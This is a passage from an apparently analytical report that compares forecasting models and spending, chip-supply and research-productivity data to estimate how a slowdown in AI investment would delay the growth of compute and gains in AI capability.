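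Users can't directly test in GATE what would happen if spending growth halved, because the planner would set spending back to the best level. They have to change something the planner responds to, such as costs or beliefs. By default, the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task, so the model leaves out doubts about returns, which drove much of the market's fall in 2026. An optional setting adds them. In Epoch AI's example, investors begin with a 50 per cent belief that AI can never automate more than half of all tasks, and they become more confident once AI passes that point. This doubt lowers investment. Epoch AI also warns that predicted investment in the first years can differ greatly from actual investment, because the model calculates an optimum and isn't designed to reproduce what companies do.

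GATE's treatment of bottlenecks does have a clear implication for spending cuts. The faster the world expands its stock of compute, the more each additional chip costs, because factories and suppliers take time to grow. With x as the yearly rate of expansion before wear and tear, the default settings make the investment needed proportional to

(1 + 2x)^4 − 1

and 30 per cent of the stock wears out each year. Suppose that the stock is growing 3.5 times a year. Halving investment then lowers its growth only to about 2.5x a year. To halve the slope, investment would have to fall by about 77 per cent. The money that disappears first is the money that was buying least, because most of it went on overcoming bottlenecks.

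The size of this effect is doubtful. At 3.5x growth, the formula implies that buyers pay about 23 times the normal cost of their chips. That is hard to believe when Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US computing capacity at least tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgement, since economists often use 2 for ordinary capital and chip production is harder to expand. The direction of the effect is more credible, because some of the extra spending in 2026 went to higher component prices. A cut in spending might therefore reduce developers' compute by less than its size in dollars suggests.

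Software in GATE responds very slowly to money. Epoch AI calculated the starting research budget of $5 billion a year from researchers' salaries, so experimental compute has no separate role. The exponent on this budget, which corresponds to λ in Jones's equation, is only 0.14, so halving the budget would at first lower the rate of software progress by about 9 per cent. Even if the budget grew 2.5x a year, the rate would take more than five years to make half of its remaining adjustment to any change, compared with about seven months when λ is 1 and compute grows 3.5x a year. Epoch AI derived the 0.14 from an estimate of about 0.4 for the chess program Stockfish, which it reduced to account for the effect of research spending on prices.

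### The proportional model and its test

Unlike Cotra, Whitfill and colleagues tie algorithmic progress to experimental compute. In their model, halving compute growth therefore halves time horizon growth, or lowers it by about 45 per cent when researchers are included.

They tested one part of this model on two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods to train models of different sizes, so comparing them shows the effect of extra training compute when algorithms stay fixed. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

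Their 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, fit this pattern fairly well. A single shared slope gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every line was perfectly straight and equally steep. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, leaving the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same training result with an ideal balance of data and model size. This raised the R² to 0.949.

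The test has some weaknesses. The Qwen time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks, and the Llama horizons were measured directly on METR's tasks, but with less care than METR usually takes. More importantly, because the test keeps methods fixed, it can't show how much new methods depend on compute. It supports the link between training runs and capability, which Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI also accept, but provides no evidence on whether a slowdown would leave 50 or 75 per cent of the old slope.

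The same data also give a rough estimate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues subtract the growth explained by training compute from total growth, which leaves efficiency gains of about 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2x to 37x.

### How much delay the proportional model predicts

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would then continue to grow at its 2029–2030 rate and that computing power per dollar would improve as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent success, they reach it seven years later than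 on the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone that was one year away on the old trend arrives one year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late.

Delays also get longer if returns to compute are falling. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a version of their model in which each tenfold increase in compute does less to extend the time horizon than the one before. This version matched the Llama and Qwen results slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and it delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Their public web tool converts any path of compute or spending into a path for the time horizon, so forecasters can replace OpenAI's projections with other figures.

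The forecast needs such a revision because the time horizon has grown faster since 2024 than the starting slope implies. If OpenAI's compute and time horizon had kept growing at nearly the same rate, compute growth would have had to rise from about 3.3x to 8x a year for the time horizon's doubling time to fall from seven months to four. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for US capacity show no such jump, though one developer's compute can grow faster than the total.

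A change in how developers train models may explain the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI Futures Project's model, points out that companies began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could expand it very quickly while it used only a small part of their training compute, but they can't once it uses most of that compute. Progress should then return towards its long-run average rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute would have risen for a while, whereas their forecast assumes that it stays constant.

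Starting from the faster slope shortens the delays. With a four-month doubling time, the one-month horizon in the example arrives in August 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the four-year delay to that milestone disappears. Later milestones would still be delayed.

OpenAI's plans have also changed. The Information's headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, while the Wall Street Journal article of late 2026 put its commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The two totals may not cover the same things, and neither gives the yearly growth used in the model. Higher spending up to 2028 would postpone the slowdown but could also make it sharper, because OpenAI would have to increase a much larger budget afterwards. Its revenue shortfall makes even the committed amount uncertain.

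### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model falls between Cotra's model and the one by Whitfill and colleagues. In it, research effort comes from both experimental compute and people, and AI systems gradually take over the people's work. The model still starts from METR's time-horizon trend, but the horizon depends on effective compute instead of calendar time. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a leading developer.

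Its compute path is more cautious than the one behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for that scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25x a year through 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. The leading company's compute would grow faster, at 3.4x a year, because its share of the world total would also grow by 50% a year.

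Dean's breakdown shows how a leading developer could escape part of a general slowdown. If the growth of the world's stock halved but the leader's share kept rising at the same pace, its compute would still grow 2.25x a year, or two-thirds of the old slope. The share can't rise like this for long, because at that pace a company with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute would have all of it within four years.

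The newer model's forecast for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the old model's. In the comparison that gives five years, slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year, and adding experimental compute as an input accounts for about another. Much of the rest comes from AI having a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated.

The developers estimate that experimental compute is currently growing about 3x a year and staff about 2x, and they expect these rates to fall to about 2x and 1.5x by 2030 if AGI has not arrived. From interviews and surveys, they estimate that ten times as much experimental compute produces about 2.5 times as much research effort, an elasticity of about 0.4 (log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 0.4). Extra programmers help much less. A hundredfold increase in coding labour roughly doubles research effort, or triples it on a more generous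 estimate that allows for other research staff. On these numbers, about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort comes from compute.

One of the developers used the model to estimate what would happen if experimental and training compute stopped growing. With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder normally arrives in 2030, but it arrives in 2039 if compute stops growing at the start of 2027. Progress over that period is about four times slower because training runs no longer get bigger and software improves about half as fast on average.

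If the stop comes at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late. Developers have had two more years to accumulate compute before the stop and are closer to building the Automated Coder. The stop still slows later progress considerably. Getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at virtually every mental task, takes four years instead of 1.3. In this model, even unlimited coding labour can raise research effort no more than fifteenfold.

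The long-run result is close to that of Whitfill and colleagues' version with researchers included, which leaves about 15 per cent of the old slope in the example if compute stops growing but hiring continues. In the AI Futures developers' simplified calculation, software growth falls to about 30 per cent of its old rate. If software and training compute had each supplied half of past progress, that is also about 15 per cent of the old total rate. The model's average over the twelve years is higher, at about a quarter, because research adjusts gradually.

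### Papers that assume an elasticity of one half

In late 2026, economists began to use similar numbers in studies of policy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long rival countries could maintain an agreed pause in AI development. The speed of progress in his model is

speed = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

so a developer needs four times the compute to double its speed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same equation to study limits on catastrophic risk. Gan lists the exponent of 0.5 among his assumptions and doesn't estimate it.

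Productivity in this model rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Developers at full speed take 18 months to get from one to the other, with compute doubling every six months. According to the model's equation, this would take 22.5 months if compute doubled only once a year, and almost 32 months if compute didn't grow. The delays are modest because the period is short and much of the productivity gain comes from the AI systems' own contribution to research.

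The result is fairly sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent is 1, and productivity is adjusted so that the full-speed period still lasts 18 months, halving the growth of compute would extend it to 26 months. Gan takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so his results don't independently support that group's timing.

### Halving compute growth in each model

The table applies the same change to each model, using the example's growth rates of 3.5x a year for both compute and algorithmic efficiency. It leaves out AI's own contribution to research except in Gan's model. The last column starts with a two-hour horizon and applies the final slope immediately, so it overstates the wait in models where software progress slows gradually.

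| Model | What slows down | Final slope, old = 100% | Time from a two-hour to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation on calendar time | Nothing | 100% | 3.5 years |
| Cotra; Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Training runs | 75% | 4.7 years |
| Davidson, research budgets protected | Training runs | 75% | 4.7 years |
| Davidson, research budgets slow equally | Training runs and software | 50% | 7.1 years |
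| *GATE* | Depends on the planner's response | No fixed answer | – |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, simplified | Training runs and part of software | about 57% | 6.2 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, with researchers | Training runs and part of software | about 55% | 6.4 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, compute only | Training runs and software | 50% | 7.1 years |
| Gan | Research speed | Not a constant slope | Not comparable (18 months becomes 22.5) |

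All these models except calendar extrapolation assume that larger training runs produce more capable models, and evidence supports this. The Llama and Qwen results show the effect with the methods held nearly constant. Forecasters can also measure how fast compute and spending have grown, although Epoch AI's change from 1.6x to 3x shows that the measured rate depends heavily on what they count.

The gap between 75 and 50 per cent comes from different assumptions about software. We can't tell from the record which are right, because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew rapidly over the same years. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the limiting input, and they call this assumption plausible but contestable. The AI Futures Project's intermediate result depends on researchers' estimates of how much extra compute would help them, which are some evidence but not a measurement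 of what happened when they got it.

The models use similar elasticities but get them from different sources. GATE's figure of 0.4 before price effects comes from a chess program, the AI Futures Project's 0.4 comes from interviews and surveys, and Gan's 0.5 is an assumption. In models where ideas get harder to find, the elasticity mainly determines how quickly software responds to a slowdown, while the final loss depends more on how much of the input to research slows down. A forecaster who accepts an elasticity of 0.5 could therefore expect a final slope anywhere between 50 and 75 per cent of the old one, depending on whether researchers, money and AI labour can replace the missing compute.

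## What the spending record shows about the growth of compute

Every forecasting model that includes a budget assumes that more money buys more computing power. History supports that assumption, because growth in training compute sped up most clearly when developers began spending much more on it. It is harder to tell whether the far larger sums spent since 2022 sped up growth again.

### The breaks around 2010 and 2018

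*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of notable AI systems since the 1950s. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, or 1.5x a year, close to the pace at which chips improved. After that it grew about 4x a year, which is more than three times as steep on a logarithmic chart.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010 and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. Researchers found that neural networks kept getting better with more training, so they used more chips for longer. The chips themselves did not suddenly start improving three times as fast. If hardware had been the only source of growth and had improved 1.4x a year, training compute would have grown about 57-fold between 2010 and 2022. At 4x a year, it grew about 17 million-fold.

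Falling spending per project can cancel out improvements in hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) that the computing power available to a typical AI program hardly rose between 1960 and 1990, although computers improved enormously. Researchers had moved from a few expensive machines to many cheap ones, so spending per program fell about as fast as computing power per dollar rose.

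Moravec's account doesn't fit neatly with steady growth of 1.5x a year over the same decades. This may be because Moravec looked at the machines that ordinary research programs ran on, while Sevilla and colleagues counted the operations behind a small number of famous systems, whose creators may have had unusually good hardware or waited unusually long for results.

Epoch AI later looked for another break in the record, using models released up to May 2024. It focused on frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. From 2010 to May 2024, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3x a year. A trend line with a break fits the data much better than a straight one, and in the version Epoch AI prefers, growth slows to 4.2x a year after about 2018.

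Epoch AI tentatively suggests that compute growth slowed because developers had used up some of the spare hardware available to them. In the early 2010s, experiments were tiny compared with the available hardware, so a team could multiply its compute by using more of the existing chips. Runs above roughly 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to pay for and build. If that is right, the slowdown happened while developers were becoming more willing to spend.

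Epoch AI also warns that neither the date of the break nor the growth rates are robust. The 80 per cent interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The 4.2x figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, and including them lowers the later rate to 3.3x. Allowing the trend line to jump as well as change slope raises the later rate to 4.8x. When Epoch AI looked at all notable models instead of the ten largest, no trend line with a break fitted reliably better than a straight one.

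Language models had a similar slowdown. From mid-2017 their training compute grew 9.5x a year, but among the largest ones growth slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the biggest AI models of any kind. Growth faster than the frontier's can be a sign of catching up, in which case it ends on its own once the models reach the frontier.

### What current growth consists of

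Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. An Epoch AI summary gives a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x.

The cost of a training run has grown 3.5x a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives compute growth of 5.2x a year. On a log scale, spending accounts for about 76 per cent of the slope and cheaper computing for 24 per cent, compared with 73 and 27 per cent in the earlier worked example.

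The close match between 5.2x and 5x is partly luck, because the trends cover different years. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that training costs had grown only 2x to 3x a year over the previous eight years. Price-performance also moves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who measured compute growth between two generations of chips could see a slowdown that disappears when the next generation arrives.

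The same growth can also be split into physical parts. For the period since 2018, Epoch AI estimates these yearly rates:

| Part | Growth per year | Share of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69x | about 41% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | about 27% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | about 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6x, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. The two results differ because Epoch AI doesn't have every figure for every model.

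Longer training runs also cost money, because the developer either rents chips for more hours or gives up other uses of its own chips. But they let training compute grow without a bigger data centre. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025, while their cost and power use doubled each year. Training compute grew faster than supercomputer performance, partly because developers spent longer training each model.

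Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029.

If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, which lowers the slope on a log scale by a fifth. Developers could make up for this by buying chips faster or by spreading one run over several data centres. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training compute can outgrow total compute only by taking a larger fraction of it, which must also stop eventually. If training compute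 slows in 2027 or 2028, after a fall in AI shares, part of the slowdown may not be due to investors.

### Did the boom after 2022 bend the line?

Spending on AI hardware rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

Supply could jump because manufacturers didn't need to build new factories to make more AI chips. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), they already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could shift production lines to AI chips.

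Training compute did not grow faster when spending jumped. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023 but trained before the boom. The largest run in Epoch's later summary is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. These estimates imply growth of 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.0x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

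This is weak evidence, though. Growth fell from 5.7x to 3.0x a year if GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, but rose from 3.5x to 5.4x if it took half as much. Larger samples are also inconclusive. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. Few estimates exist for closed models after early 2025. Growth could have sped up or slowed down moderately without this record showing it.

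Chip sales jumped sixfold without an obvious jump in training compute, partly because the old trend was already so steep. If the cost of a run grows 3.5x a year, a run that costs $100 million today becomes a $1.2 billion run in two years and a $15 billion run in four. Capex at the largest cloud companies grew more slowly, by about 70 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even the 118 per cent rise in the third quarter of 2026 is only a factor of 2.2.

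In percentage terms, total spending grew more slowly than the training costs required to stay on the old trend. Staying on that trend took a spending boom, and one of this size may not last much longer because capex at the largest spenders is growing faster than the economy. At five companies, it reached 2.3 per cent of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33 per cent in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

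### Who uses the new compute

Training costs could grow faster than total spending because frontier developers used only a small part of the world's AI compute and could take a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power). The shares below assume that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide, which is Epoch AI's estimate if new chips take three months to install.

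| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had less than 40 per cent. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, image and video tools, and many other things. Capex also pays for all of these.

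AI developers use a large part of their own compute to serve customers. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, but the share used for inference rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half, with the rest going to research and development (R&D). Those shares imply that its R&D compute grew only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

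If final training runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a company can double the size of those runs by cutting about a ninth of its experiments. Total compute therefore limits training compute only loosely from one year to the next, but tightly over five or ten years.

Frontier developers are also taking a larger share of the world's computing power, which leaves less room for their share to keep rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the total and keep growing 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

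After that, their compute can't grow faster than the industry's. To keep it growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, starting from about $1 trillion. If the world's stock kept tripling each year instead, the slope of their compute growth on a log scale would fall by about a fifth, even with no change in spending growth.

### Shortages and higher prices

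Some of the money spent in 2026 bought no extra computing power because demand for AI services had outgrown the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, was growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand was growing about 10x.

Developers responded by rationing compute. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, Anthropic began metering use during peak weekday hours, and Google limited free access to Gemini 3. These examples all involve products, so they don't show whether training also lost compute.

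By May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had also risen about 30 per cent that year, Epoch AI reported. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, later put the increase in short-term prices since February at more than 40 per cent. He calculates that Google is paying SpaceX about twice the short-term market price for 110,000 chips, because a large developer needs security and scale that the short-term market can't offer. A 40 per cent price rise would cancel most of a year's normal gain in price-performance for anyone paying it.

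When Google or Anthropic outbids another customer to rent existing chips, rents rise but the world's total compute stays the same. The winning bidder gets more compute, which may even help frontier training. Higher prices for components such as memory do slow the growth of total compute, because each dollar of capex buys fewer chips.

Memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components by spring 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Newer chips may also carry more memory, so the change in share doesn't measure how much memory prices rose. But a memory shortage now affects most of a chip's component costs.

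Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Packaging is the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into one unit. Factories could have made more processors. More spending can't quickly end such a shortage, because extra orders push up the price of memory and packaging until suppliers expand.

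Patel thinks the price of renting chips could rise much further. He argues that if one H100 could run an AI system as good as a human software engineer, renting it should cost more than $250,000 a year at current wages, about 15 times today's price. He concedes that the value of an extra engineer would fall if there were ten million more of them. His argument is still a reason to expect better models to make chips more expensive, so spending could grow rapidly while compute grows much less.

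The spending record also suggests that a cut by one developer would at first shift compute to others. While buyers are waiting for chips, another developer would use the same chips at a slightly lower price. Total compute would fall below its previous trend only once the cut reduced orders for new chips.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

The most direct figures on developers' spending come from company filings and reports rather than their suppliers' capex. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, November 2026) finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about 3x a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

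If developers got the full benefit of better price-performance, 3x annual growth in spending would give OpenAI about 4.5x annual growth in compute. Its disclosed power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI converts into a 17-fold increase in computing power, or about 4.1x a year. Over those two years, compute grew roughly as the simple equation predicts.

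In 2026 a dollar of spending probably bought less training compute than before, at least for Anthropic. The company ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of short-term compute at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to about $17 billion at the same time, so much of the new spending may have gone to serving paying customers. The 4x growth in Anthropic's spending therefore doesn't reliably show how much its training compute grew.

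Nor do these figures, which end in September, contain a slump. Both companies were still expanding much faster than the industry's capex.

Counting arithmetic operations can also understate what the money bought. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, November 2026) compares two measures of the world's AI hardware. Raw compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6×. Running an agent depends heavily on how fast chips can move data to and from memory and to each other, so hardware that moves data faster can serve far more agents with only moderately more arithmetic.

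Some of this gain may also apply to training. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many tasks, and producing those attempts is the same kind of work as serving users. A developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning could have gained more from new hardware in 2026 than a chart of training compute shows. The size of that gain is unknown, and it may not recur with each generation of chips.

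### Lead times

Money takes longer to become compute as the amounts get larger. Epoch AI's essay on lead times, which uses data up to mid-2025, gives these rough estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
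| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In the 2010s, a research team with more money could get more compute within days, but a company that wants ten times the compute of today's largest data centres has to wait for buildings, power and possibly factories.

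Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing about 2.2x a year, and at that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to around 2035. The delays accumulate because investors who wait for returns before each expansion have to wait longer every time.

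The five-year slip is a rough estimate. Epoch AI puts the extra lead time per tenfold increase at about a year in one place and eight months in another, and considers four months plausible. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one or two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors might not wait for each round of returns if they trusted forecasts of how much more useful larger models would be.

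The slowdown hasn't reached the leading developers yet. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so its spending is growing faster than when Epoch AI wrote the essay. Construction has also been fairly quick, and Epoch AI now finds that gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build. The essay projected that Meta's Hyperion site would exceed 1.5 gigawatts only in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now estimates that it will reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

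Epoch AI thought in 2025 that even if growth in total compute slowed, developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by taking capacity from other uses.

Capex is also a poor guide to the same year's compute because of lead times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of the spending goes to leases and power contracts for capacity that will open later. Capex from 2026 will still be adding computing power in 2028.

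### What happens after a cut

Existing chips keep working, so the stock of compute can grow even when spending is flat. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been tripling every year, so that two-thirds of it is less than a year old, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much performance as it did the year before. If capex then stays flat, the next year's purchases double the stock. The table gives the stock's yearly growth for several spending paths, ignoring retired chips and construction delays.

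| Capex | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling each year | 3.0x | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| Stays flat | 2.0x | 1.75x | 1.64x |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Falls by 90%, then stays flat | 1.1x | 1.14x | 1.18x |

If capex halved, it would be one of the worst slumps the technology industry has ever had, but the stock of compute would still grow by half in the first year. This is why Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop if frontier compute slows down around 2029. The slowdown would still be large, because growth of 1.5x a year is only 37 per cent as steep as tripling every year on a logarithmic chart.

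A cut in spending could take effect faster than an increase. Servers make up about 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre and take about half a year to get. A company with a half-finished building could avoid most of the remaining spending by not buying servers for it. It can't expand that quickly unless it already has a building with power.

Long-term contracts slow developers' cuts to compute spending. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long-term contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. An earlier prospectus gave a smaller total, and about 80 per cent of that planned spending was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited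 in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

If a developer gives up its capacity, another can take it over. In 2026, for example, xAI rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. If a developer failed, its chips would also become available, and in a slump its rivals could probably rent them for less. A slump could therefore reduce the number of frontier developers while the largest training runs continued to grow.

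Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. If it reduced its bookings in December 2026 because of the fall in AI shares, most of the effect on its compute would appear between December 2027 and June 2028.

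## Evidence from chips and other technologies

Spending on AI has risen almost continuously, so AI's history offers little evidence of what happens when spending accelerates or stops. Other technologies have longer histories, and in a few cases their budgets changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to how well the work was going.

### Moore's law and research effort

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

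In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip-makers and 11 equipment makers. They divided the total by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of graduates the money could have hired each year. Between 1971 and 2014, that number rose 8-fold if they count only research that patents link closely to semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader count.

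They assumed that density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year rather than measuring each year's growth. That is a logarithmic rate, equal to about 41 per cent in ordinary terms. But according to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years. A slowdown would strengthen the finding that each doubling takes more research than the last.

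These figures rule out the theory that density's growth rate is proportional to the amount of research, since 18 times the research did not make density grow 18 times as fast. Two explanations remain. Spending on chip research may have hardly mattered, and density grew because of wider scientific progress that would have happened anyway. Or each doubling may have been harder than the one before, and the industry kept density growing at a steady rate only by spending more on research.

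Bloom and colleagues favour the second reading, which fits the way the industry works. The next doubling is often a research programme's target, so companies may raise their budgets when it gets harder to reach. But steady growth in density alongside rising budgets is compatible with both readings. To tell them apart, we would need a case where research budgets changed for some outside reason, and then check whether density left its trend.

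The change would also have to last a long time. Suppose the second reading is right and the industry had frozen its research effort after decades of growth at 6.8 per cent a year. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of density would then fall slowly:

growth after t years = old growth / (1 + 0.068 × t)

After a five-year budget freeze, chip density would still be growing about 30 per cent a year instead of 41, and chips would be about a fifth less dense than on the old trend. The logarithmic growth rate would take about 15 years to halve, or between 13 and 21 years using the other industry-wide counts of research effort. A freeze of two or three years would be almost invisible, even if spending drove the whole trend in the long run.

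AI software should respond much faster than chips. In the earlier example, where experimental compute grows 3.5x a year, the same calculation implies that efficiency growth would halve less than ten months after a freeze. This is because chip researchers built up their effort over decades, while most of the compute in AI research is new. The long, smooth record of Moore's law therefore isn't a good reason to expect AI algorithms to keep improving at the same pace through a slump.

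Forecasters also can't apply the chip industry's numbers to AI, because the rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, varies widely between fields. It is only 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research is counted. AI could lie anywhere in this range. It is also a young field, which may matter because Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. If AI is still at that early stage, researchers might sustain the pace of progress for a while without a growing budget.

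The general pattern does carry over to AI. Research productivity fell in almost every case they examined, and in more than 85 per cent of their sample of companies. That supports the assumption, central to the theory above, that steady progress usually needs growing effort. It doesn't show how much of AI's progress would disappear if the effort stopped growing.

### Why steady growth hides its cause

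The cost of manufactured goods raises a similar puzzle. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone makes.

The two laws have opposite implications for a spending cut, but they are nearly impossible to tell apart when production grows steadily. Suppose that cost falls at a rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g:

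cost = a × e^(−mt) and production = b × e^(gt)

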